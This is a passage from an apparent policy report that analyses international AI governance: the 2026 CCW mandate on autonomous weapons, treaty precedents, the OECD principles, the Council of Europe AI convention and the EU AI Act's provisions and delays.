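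By Thursday evening all the operative parts of the plan were in square brackets, which mark disputed words in a diplomatic draft. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" instead of "protocol". A heavily qualified sentence suggested that the result would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".

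Those last two words would have required anyone who proposed a new rule to show first that it was necessary, while clarifying and codifying would have needed no special justification. Because the talks worked by consensus, a state that thought existing law sufficient could have blocked a new rule by denying that it was needed.

On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiating a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" IHL and to develop further rules "where appropriate", an easier condition to meet than necessity. But the CCW is already a framework for protocols, and nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol would be.

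The treaty's supporters made repeated concessions during the night. The "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday the screen showed "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title includes the words "Prohibitions or Restrictions". By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing.

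The change of verb probably matters less than the loss of "protocol". In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's own initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted that binding treaty in 2024. Unlike that committee, which knew from the start that it was writing a convention, the weapons group doesn't know whether it is writing a treaty.

### The new mandate and the reactions to it

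Under the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the group is to produce an instrument setting out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to autonomous weapons and concrete ways to implement them. According to 日本時事新聞, the group will consider how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states implement it, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. The old dispute about whether existing law is enough has therefore become part of the group's task. In 2028 the group is to recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group must adopt the report containing this recommendation by consensus.

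The group will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027, which gives it 20 days over two years instead of the 30 in Schialer's plan. The parties also formally endorsed the September elements, which gives the restatement a somewhat higher status than a report by experts.

*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, as calling the mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, though it saw a strong signal in the number of states that wanted such a mandate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement". The Swiss news agency report in Blick, *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026),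 more neutrally described a decision to draw up a framework, with a binding agreement out of reach for now.

Løvold overstates the American success in concluding that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. Both keep the veto, as they wanted, but the US government had also asked for an explicitly non-binding text and a report in 2031, and the conference accepted neither. The treaty's supporters kept their 2028 date and the possibility of a protocol, but gave up any assurance of reaching one.

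### Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions

The CCW has produced a new prohibition before, in 1995, when its parties banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Restating the existing IHL rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering would not have settled the issue. US Army lawyers had concluded in 1988 that using lasers against soldiers did not violate that rule, while Sweden and the ICRC thought it did. With the new protocol, the parties did not have to decide who was right.

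The ban on blinding lasers was fairly easy to accept because it was narrow. It lets armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even though these lasers can blind people by accident. Blinding lasers were also new, and few armies depended on them. The United States dropped its opposition shortly before the conference. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case because states still disagree about what counts as one, and many armies expect autonomy to be useful, especially where an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator. If a ban covers weapons that armies want, its supporters cannot expect the major powers to give them up as readily as they gave up blinding lasers.

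States took a different route on landmines. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Armies could still use, for example, detectable mines in marked minefields or mines that destroyed themselves after a time. Many governments thought this was inadequate. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban. Negotiators finished the treaty in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in December. The United States asked for exceptions, including for Korea, and stayed out when it didn't get them.

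The 1996 compromise therefore did not replace a stronger rule, and it probably hastened one by showing supporters of a ban how little they could expect from the CCW. But those supporters also had a simple demand, a government willing to host the talks, and many states that had already decided to give up the weapon.

In November 2006 the CCW's Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Norway opened separate talks in February 2007. States adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in Oslo that December.

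The CCW then kept working on its own, weaker protocol. A 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 while letting states use many newer ones, subject to conditions. The United States supported the draft and said it would require the country to give up more than two million of its cluster munitions. About 50 states rejected it, mainly because a new treaty permitting some of these weapons would undermine the existing ban. Their objection was reasonable, but it blocked a protocol that would have bound countries that still have not joined the Oslo treaty.

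### What a treaty without the main military powers achieves

The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have reduced the stockpiles of many armies, even though the United States, Russia and China belong to neither. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, parties to the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions.

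Such treaties can also influence states that haven't joined them. A government may avoid a weapon because using it would complicate joint operations with allies that have banned it. Manufacturers may also lose customers. The United States hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after 1991, although it never joined the treaty banning them.

The influence has limits in a major war, as Russia has shown by using mines extensively in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. A working paper for the cluster treaty's latest review, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), credits the treaty with strengthening the norm against these weapons, but also records that countries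 are joining more slowly and that the weapons are still being used, transferred and produced.

Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count mines as soldiers destroy them, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that attacks by itself, and a software update may turn one into the other. A treaty could still stop its parties from buying certain systems and give their weapons reviewers a definite standard, but it would do less to reassure them that their neighbors were complying.

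Whether a strict treaty with few military powers is better than a weak text with all of them depends on how many attacks each would prevent. Suppose the treaty's parties would otherwise carry out 20% of the attacks it bans, and joining would stop 90% of these. The treaty would then prevent 18% of such attacks worldwide (0.20 × 0.90). A voluntary text endorsed by everyone would have to prevent the same share to do equally well. A precise text that armies wrote into their orders might achieve that, but it seems unlikely for one that only repeats rules they already claim to follow.

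### Majority votes and voluntary declarations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW's parties to finish the elements with a view to future negotiations. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to move to negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

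These votes show that very few governments openly oppose negotiations, but the 163 that voted for the resolution may not all want a treaty. Some, probably including South Korea, might prefer a non-binding instrument. The United States became less supportive as the majority demanded more. It had voted for the first resolution on these weapons in 2023, when sponsors mainly wanted a report from the UN Secretary-General.

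The General Assembly could also start or finish a treaty itself. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out that states had another procedural option if consensus failed. Unlike the arms trade negotiators, however, supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have only elements of a treaty, not a complete text.

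Governments have also signed voluntary declarations on military AI more generally. More than 50 states have joined the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023. Much of it reaffirms IHL, but some measures are more specific, such as making it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, which IHL does not expressly require. The CCW's September elements contain a similar measure, to be taken where feasible. The measure is still voluntary. The idea may have spread from the declaration to the CCW talks, although the same engineers and officials might well have suggested it in both places.

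A separate series of summits, REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined. The number of signatories fell as the texts became more detailed, which suggests that voluntary texts do not steadily build support for stricter ones. Political changes in Washington may explain part of the decline, but a process that depends on goodwill is vulnerable to such changes.

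### Does agreement on old rules carry new ones or replace them?

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2000) explain why states might begin with a modest text. They treat law as harder when it is more binding and more precise, and when it gives a court or other body more authority to interpret and apply it. Softer law is easier to negotiate and intrudes less on sovereignty. It lets states learn how a rule works before they commit themselves, and it can become a step towards harder law. Abbott and Snidal also stress that softer law can be the better choice in its own right.

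The September elements are soft in all three respects. They don't bind anyone or give any institution the power to interpret them, and negotiators removed much of their precision. The loss of precision particularly weakens the argument about learning. An army that tried limiting each autonomous search to 20 minutes would find out whether it could fight that way, but it would learn very little from trying to keep searches suitably short, because almost any duration could comply.

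Some of the record supports the hopeful view that the talks are leading towards new rules. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft rose from 42 to more than 70 within a year, and the group now has to write an instrument, not just elements of one. The seven states that wanted a protocol within a year proposed starting from the September elements, so even the states most impatient for a treaty found the restatement useful.

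However, agreement did not grow among the states blocking a treaty. After 12 years of talks, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The United States, which had once sponsored draft prohibitions, now argued for a non-binding text. Before the conference, the ICRC observed that the group had been unable to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. One of the 2019 guiding principles was that states cannot transfer accountability to machines. The 2026 elements repeat that principle almost unchanged and add no rule on who is accountable when a machine makes the mistake.

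Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack (2010) argue in *Hard vs. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding rules tend to support each other when states want broadly the same result, but that states use one kind of text to resist or weaken the other when they disagree about who should bear the burden. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require the states with the most advanced programs to give up an advantage, while a state without such weapons would give up little. On this theory, one would expect the advanced states to offer a non-binding text as an alternative to a treaty, as the United States did. The 2011 fight over cluster munitions was similar, except that both competing texts were binding.

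The talks meet part of this report's definition of delay. About 100 states were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, whereas only a few states in the UN cyber talks had backed Russia's proposed convention. The weapons talks also had at least one reasonably definite rule available, a ban on autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot predict. According to the ICRC, this ban had wide support but was left out of the final text.

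It is harder to show that the restatement caused the delay. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia could have vetoed a treaty there even if no text had restated existing IHL. The consensus rule therefore better explains why the CCW has no negotiating mandate. The restatement would have caused the delay only if it kept supporters of a treaty from negotiating somewhere else.

There is some evidence that the November deal as a whole had this effect. Supporters accepted it because they did not want to leave with nothing, and they now have a reason to wait for the 2028 report. In 2006, when the CCW gave supporters of a cluster munitions ban nothing they could use, Norway opened its own talks within three months. An agreement that looks like progress can keep a coalition inside the CCW longer than an open failure would. But partial success does not always keep supporters there, since the landmine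 campaign left despite getting new binding rules in 1996.

Nobody can yet tell which precedent the talks will follow. Supporters could open separate negotiations in 2027 and still take part in the expert group, as many states did with cluster munitions. If they wait, a ban may be harder to negotiate, because by 2028 more armies could depend on these weapons than ever depended on blinding lasers. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used them in Ukraine and Gaza.

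## Did the OECD principles and later human rights texts change anything?

The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) has 38 members, mostly rich democracies. In May 2019, its members adopted the first AI principles that governments had agreed on together. Governments have since written further declarations, an EU regulation and a human rights treaty, so we can check what these later texts took from the OECD principles.

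### The five principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. OECD members revised it in 2023 and 2024. It is not binding, so the table applies the strike-out test to the principles as if they were a statute in a country that already has laws on discrimination, data protection, consumer protection and product safety.

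| Principle | What it mostly repeats | What goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth and well-being | Policy goals such as reducing inequality | Pursuing benefits for people and the planet, which is too vague to enforce |
| Rule of law, human rights, fairness and privacy | Bans on discrimination, data protection, labor rights | Safeguards such as human oversight; addressing misinformation that AI amplifies |
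| Transparency and explainability | Consumers' and data subjects' rights to some information | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; explaining outputs so that people can challenge them |
| Robustness, security and safety | Product safety | Ways to override, repair or decommission a system |
| Accountability | Responsibility for harm under general law | Traceability; risk management in every phase of a system's life |

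In a country with weaker laws, the second principle would add more than the table suggests. Human rights treaties mainly bind states, but the principle addresses "AI actors", which includes companies that build or operate AI. If no statute required companies to respect a particular right, copying the principle into law would create that duty.

Traceability, which states also debated in the weapons talks, would matter if a rejected applicant in the earlier hiring example sued the firm. To answer her claim, the firm would need to know which version of the tool rejected her, what information the tool received and what data the vendor trained it on. Discrimination law gives the firm a reason to keep records of this, but may not require them. Data protection law may require some of those that concern personal data. A general duty of traceability would therefore partly spell out existing duties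 and partly add a new one.

The 2024 revision of the OECD principles added a clause on overriding a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Product safety law may require a manufacturer to sell a safe product without necessarily requiring a way for people to stop it. The clause would add that design requirement, though "as appropriate" leaves open which systems it covers. For an AI agent that works on many computers at once, someone would have to keep the necessary access and test whether the shutdown works.

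### What the recommendation commits a government to

OECD decisions legally bind all members except those that abstain. The AI principles are a recommendation, which according to the OECD is only a political commitment, with an expectation that governments will do their best to implement it. A government that ignores the principles may have to explain itself to other governments, but nobody can take it to court for that.

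The commitment is also loose in substance. Governments should "review and adapt, as appropriate" their rules on AI, so a government that reviews its laws and changes nothing can claim to have complied. Still, the recommendation leaves open whether existing law is enough. Its preamble notes that human rights, consumer, data protection and competition law are already relevant to AI, but adds that some of these frameworks may need assessment and that governments may need new approaches.

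An OECD committee has to report regularly on how the recommendation is working. The first report, OECD (2024), concluded that governments were implementing it and that it was a significant and useful reference for national policy. This is weak evidence of influence, because the OECD was assessing its own text and a government that reports a transparency law under the transparency principle might have passed that law anyway.

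### How the OECD definition entered binding law

The evidence is much better for the definition of an AI system. The OECD revised its definition on 8 November 2023. EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later, and the Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
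| How it works | "makes" predictions and so on | "infers" from input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | Same as OECD 2023 | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Effect | Influences "real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Same as OECD 2023 | "may influence" them |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Systems "vary in their levels" | "designed to operate with varying levels" | Same as OECD 2023 |
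| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | System "may exhibit" it | Same as OECD 2023 |

The drafters recorded the OECD's influence on their definitions, so the evidence goes beyond similar wording. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note on the final compromise, explains that negotiators changed the AI Act's definition to align it more closely with international work, notably the OECD's. The Council of Europe's drafters said in their explanatory report that they took their definition from the OECD's November 2023 revision.

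EU drafts also influenced the OECD's wording. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act listed "content" among the outputs of AI, two years before the OECD did. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version with "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments", phrases that the OECD adopted in November. In an article on the revision, the OECD gave technical reasons for the changes but also called them a timely chance to align with processes in the EU and Japan. So the OECD was partly a place where governments agreed on common wording, including some they had already drafted themselves.

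Without the OECD, the EU would still have defined AI, but probably differently. The 2021 proposal defined it as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. The final definition depends on what a system does. The AI Act's duties apply only to systems that meet this definition, so a company can face a fine partly because of wording that governments worked out in a non-binding OECD text.

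The EU did change how the definition treats autonomy. The OECD dropped "designed to operate with varying levels" because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time. Its text mentions autonomy in a separate sentence, which only observes that systems differ. The AI Act kept the phrase, and some autonomy is a necessary condition under the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The practical difference is probably small, because under the guidelines a system that needs a person to type in its input still has enough autonomy if it generates the output by itself.

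The same words can still cover different systems in different places. The Commission's guidelines exclude some systems that use well-established methods such as linear or logistic regression, even though those systems can infer in a narrow way. The guidelines are not binding, and a country outside the EU has no reason to follow them when it applies the convention's nearly identical definition.

The EU and the Council of Europe copied the OECD's wording for the definition of an AI system into their own texts, instead of referring to whatever definition the OECD currently uses. Neither text will therefore change if the OECD revises its definition again. The OECD can still affect how people interpret them. For example, the Commission's guidelines cite an OECD memorandum to explain the phases of an AI system's life.

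The influence of the principles themselves is much harder to trace. California passed a law in 2018 that requires some automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote. EU data protection law had already given people a right to information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Both came before the OECD's transparency principle, so a later law with a similar duty could have taken it from either of them, from the OECD, or from no earlier text.

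### The G20 and the G7

In June 2019, about a month after the OECD adopted its recommendation, the leaders of the G20 welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it. This clearly extended the OECD's influence to countries outside it, including China, India and Russia. But the G20 principles, like the OECD recommendation, aren't binding. China has since adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, but these also serve its own aim of controlling online content, so its 2019 endorsement is weak evidence that the rules came from the principles.

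The G7's Hiroshima AI Process followed in October 2023 with guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later added a voluntary reporting framework, which the OECD describes as a way to make companies' measures against risk more transparent and easier to compare. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic were among the companies that filed reports in 2025.

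The framework is more specific than the OECD's text because it turns a general principle of accountability into questions that a company can answer, though it does not require companies to answer them. Outsiders can compare a published answer with the company's later behavior. But the answer does not show that the G7 changed that behavior, because a company that already tested its models for dangerous abilities could just describe those tests. Better evidence would be a practice that a company started in order to have something to report.

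### The General Assembly resolution of 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 states co-sponsored the text. The resolution covers only non-military AI and is not binding.

In the main human rights statement of its AI resolution, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that the rights people have offline must also be protected online, as the UN Human Rights Council had said since 2012. The Assembly added that this protection applies throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

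Another paragraph calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". A state that uses such a system is already breaking that law. But the paragraph also covers systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights, so a police force might have to stop using unreliable facial recognition before it led to a wrongful arrest. Human rights law already requires some precautions. If this part of the paragraph were binding, it would make existing duties more specific and perhaps add to them.

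No state voted against the resolution, so it is some evidence of what states accept as law. But it doesn't define undue risk or set up a body to decide whether a system poses one, so states could support it without expecting to give up any system they were using.

### What the Council of Europe convention adds

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. It is a treaty, so once in force it would bind the states that join it.

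Much of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) repeats existing duties. Article 4, for example, requires states to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with their obligations to protect human rights. According to the explanatory report, no provision is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations, but the report later refers to "specific new obligations" in the articles on remedies. These statements are compatible if the rights stay the same and states get new duties about how to protect them.

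**Remedies.** Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, and the system wrongly rejects a disabled tenant. Human rights law may already entitle her to an effective remedy, and the first paragraph of Article 14 requires one only to the extent that a state's international obligations already do. The second paragraph is more useful to her because it requires the state to ensure that someone documents relevant information about the system, that she gets enough of it to contest the decision where appropriate, and that she can complain to a competent authority. In many countries this would make her existing right to a remedy more specific, but in a country where agencies could keep such information secret, it would add a new duty.

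The duty to document applies only to AI systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and each state decides which systems those are. A state must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with AI.

**Risk assessment.** Article 16 requires states to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. In the housing example, the city might have to test the system on past applications before using it on new ones. General human rights law requires states to prevent some violations, but it doesn't usually prescribe these steps. States must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, although each state decides which uses are incompatible with human rights.

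The convention requires each state to have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. Each state must also report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. A state that respected everyone's rights but never sent a report would break the convention, so the reporting duty is clearly an addition.

The convention is harder to enforce internationally. States that disagree about it must seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. It has no clause like the one in the Genocide Convention that allowed Bosnia to sue Serbia before the International Court of Justice. It also creates no court for individuals, though people in the Council of Europe's member states can complain to the European Court of Human Rights about violations of the European Convention on Human Rights.

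Most articles require a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so how much it has to change depends on its existing law. According to the explanatory report, existing legislation may be enough, and so may administrative measures, guidance or court decisions. A country with strong data protection and equality bodies might have to do little more than report. This flexibility is reasonable where the old measures work, but it also lets a government claim that weak ones comply.

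### Private companies and the convention

The convention treats a company differently depending on whether it acts for a public authority. If a city hires a contractor to run its benefits system, the state must apply the convention to the contractor as it would to the city. If a bank uses similar software to reject loan applicants, the state only has to address the risks "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose" of the convention. It can do so by applying the main chapters to private companies or by taking other appropriate measures, which can be voluntary.

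Each state has to declare its approach. Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the main chapters to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures, according to the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply those chapters by implementing the AI Act. The convention will therefore probably give companies in the EU few duties beyond those in EU law, though it would make it harder for the EU to repeal those duties later.

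The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiation documents and found that the negotiators had lowered the convention's concrete level of protection, including in its approach to risk. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, took part in the talks. A flexible text was probably easier for such a varied group to sign.

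Even the flexible text has attracted few ratifications so far. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, according to the Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from member states. If the fourth came on 10 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

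Until the convention enters into force, its duties on remedies, risk and oversight bind nobody. The delay does not seem to come from a restatement replacing a stronger treaty, since states that have not ratified this convention would hardly have ratified a stricter one sooner. A convention that fully covered companies was a reasonably definite alternative. Norway and the EU were evidently willing to accept that coverage, but it is unclear whether many other states were.

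### Do principles take the place of rules?

By 2019 there were already many sets of AI principles. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena's *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) analyzed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Transparency appeared in 73, fairness or justice in 68 and privacy in 47, but no principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered and how to carry them out. Two organisations could both endorse transparency when one meant publishing source code and the other meant giving customers a short notice.

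Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that this apparent agreement will achieve little by itself. Many of the documents resemble medical ethics, which relies on principles such as respecting patients' autonomy and avoiding harm. In Mittelstadt's view, principles work in medicine because of the institutions around them, and AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

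1. *Common aims and duties to the people affected.* Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of improving the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers usually work for companies, whose interests may conflict with those of users.
2. *A professional history.* Doctors have had centuries to develop norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable tradition.
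3. *Proven ways to put principles into practice.* Hospitals have ethics committees, professional guidance and a long record of cases. In AI, it was unclear how a developer should get from "fairness" to a design decision.
4. *Accountability.* A doctor who behaves badly can lose the license to practice or face a malpractice suit. Developers rarely faced anything similar.

The fourth premise is weaker than it was in 2019, because the AI Act and some US state laws now penalize breaches of certain duties. The third is weaker too, because developers have better ways of testing models, although they still have to decide which results are acceptable. The first remains strong wherever a company makes money from something that harms its users.

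The history of medicine supports the general argument. The Belmont Report of 1979 is an influential American statement of principles for research on human subjects. It came from a commission that Congress created in 1974, after the public learned that researchers had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The same statute required institutions to set up review boards for federally funded research, so the principles guided people who already had a legal duty to review studies. This doesn't mean that principles are useless without such institutions. Mittelstadt claims only that they are not enough, and one of his proposals is to license developers of high-risk AI.

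Critics who speak of "ethics washing" argue that companies and governments use ethical language to look responsible and avoid regulation. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about an expert group he belonged to, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The final guidelines described these only as critical concerns.

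This shows that the group weakened a proposal for definite rules, but not that the guidelines delayed a law. Showing a delay would require evidence that many governments were ready to legislate in 2019 and held back because of the guidelines. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines, and the final act bans some forms of social scoring. It does not cover military AI, so the red line on autonomous weapons never became EU law.

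In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti replies to part of the criticism. She accepts that companies use ethics to protect themselves from regulation, but objects to critics who therefore dismiss ethics altogether. Moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, and people need it to decide what a law should require or whether a company's ethics program is a sham. Even the claim that regulation would be better than self-regulation rests partly on moral judgments.

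Her reply is a convincing defense of moral reasoning, but a weaker defense of lists of principles. A government can adopt the OECD's five principles without examining any reasons, and the list doesn't explain what to do when two of them conflict. For example, making a model's decisions easier to trace may require keeping more personal data. Someone has to decide how much privacy to give up, and the principles leave that to the context.

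### Evidence about conduct

There is less evidence about whether principles change what people do than about whether they influence legal texts. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, affects decisions in software work. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Explicitly telling participants to consider the code had no observed effect on their answers. This suggests that reading principles is not enough, though we can learn little from it about a code that managers enforce or that engineers use for years.

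*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023 on matters such as testing and security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Because the scores rely on public evidence, a company that kept its promises but disclosed little could still score low. As with the G7 reports, a high score does not show that a company acted because of its promise.

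Measuring the effect of the OECD principles on national laws would involve a similar comparison. Suppose 60% of the countries that adopted the principles later required chatbots to identify themselves, and 50% of similar countries outside the agreement did too. The difference of 10 percentage points would be a better estimate of the principles' effect than the full 60%, but it could still be too high if governments already planning such laws were more likely to adopt the principles.

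## Which parts of the EU AI Act repeat earlier law?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024. Unlike the OECD principles, it is binding law, so one can apply the strike-out test without imagining that a country has adopted it. Most of its duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one in their work. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

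The Act's main rules form four groups. Article 5 bans certain practices. Chapter III regulates "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of medical devices and other products covered by the laws in Annex I, and systems for hiring, credit scoring and other uses listed in Annex III. In some situations, Article 50 requires disclosure that AI is involved. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

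The table sorts some provisions from the viewpoint of a company that already has to follow EU data protection, equality and copyright law.

| Provision | Place on the scale | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 2(7), first sentence: data protection law covers personal data used under the Act | Restates | February 2025 |
| Art. 5(8): other EU prohibitions still apply | Restates, as a savings clause | February 2025 |
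| Art. 5(1)(e): no untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | Mostly specifies | February 2025 |
| Art. 5(1)(g): no inferring race or beliefs from biometric data | Adds, by removing exceptions | February 2025 |
| Art. 4a: permission to use sensitive data to detect bias | Changes old law | July 2026 |
| Art. 26(9): using the provider's information in a data protection assessment | Specifies | December 2027 |
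| Art. 27: fundamental rights impact assessment | Adds | December 2027 |
| Arts. 43 and 49: conformity assessment and registration | Adds | December 2027 in practice |
| Art. 86: right to an explanation | Adds, where EU law does not already grant it | Unclear |
| Art. 53(1)(c): copyright policy | Adds a duty about an old duty | August 2025 |

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It moved several dates, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

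- The rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- The rules for AI in Annex I products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.
- Providers that already had a content generator on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable way.

The existing bans, the rules for general-purpose models and the other disclosure duties kept their dates. National market surveillance authorities also received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice a country can begin enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

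For many systems, the high-risk rules will apply even later, or never. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. A vendor that sells its first copy on 1 December 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2031 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

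EU lawmakers adopted the new high-risk rules and then postponed their start date. This differs from the delay that critics of restatements complain about, in which a restatement takes the place of new rules.

### Savings clauses that do some work

The first sentence of Article 2(7) only restates earlier law. It applies EU data protection law to personal data processed in connection with the Act, to which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply anyway. The next sentence is a savings clause, which leaves the GDPR unaffected except by Articles 4a and 59. Those articles permit some uses of personal data that the GDPR might not allow on its own.

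Article 5(8) keeps other EU prohibitions in force when an AI practice infringes them. Without it, a company might argue that Article 5 lists every AI practice the EU prohibits and that any practice not listed is legal.

Article 2(11) probably changes the law more than the other provisions that look like reminders. It lets member states keep or introduce rules on AI at work that protect workers better. The Act harmonizes national law, and its first recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) describes it as preventing member states from restricting AI unless the Act explicitly authorizes them to. Without Article 2(11), a vendor could have challenged a country's stricter rules on hiring software.

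In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including its rule on automated decisions. The savings clause in Article 2(7) refers to the GDPR as it stands at any given time. If lawmakers adopt the proposal, the clause will therefore preserve the amended GDPR, even where it protects people less than the version in force when the clause was written.

### Bans that overlap with older law

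The non-binding *EU Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, discuss how each ban relates to other EU law. The old and new rules often overlap substantially, but they rarely cover exactly the same conduct.

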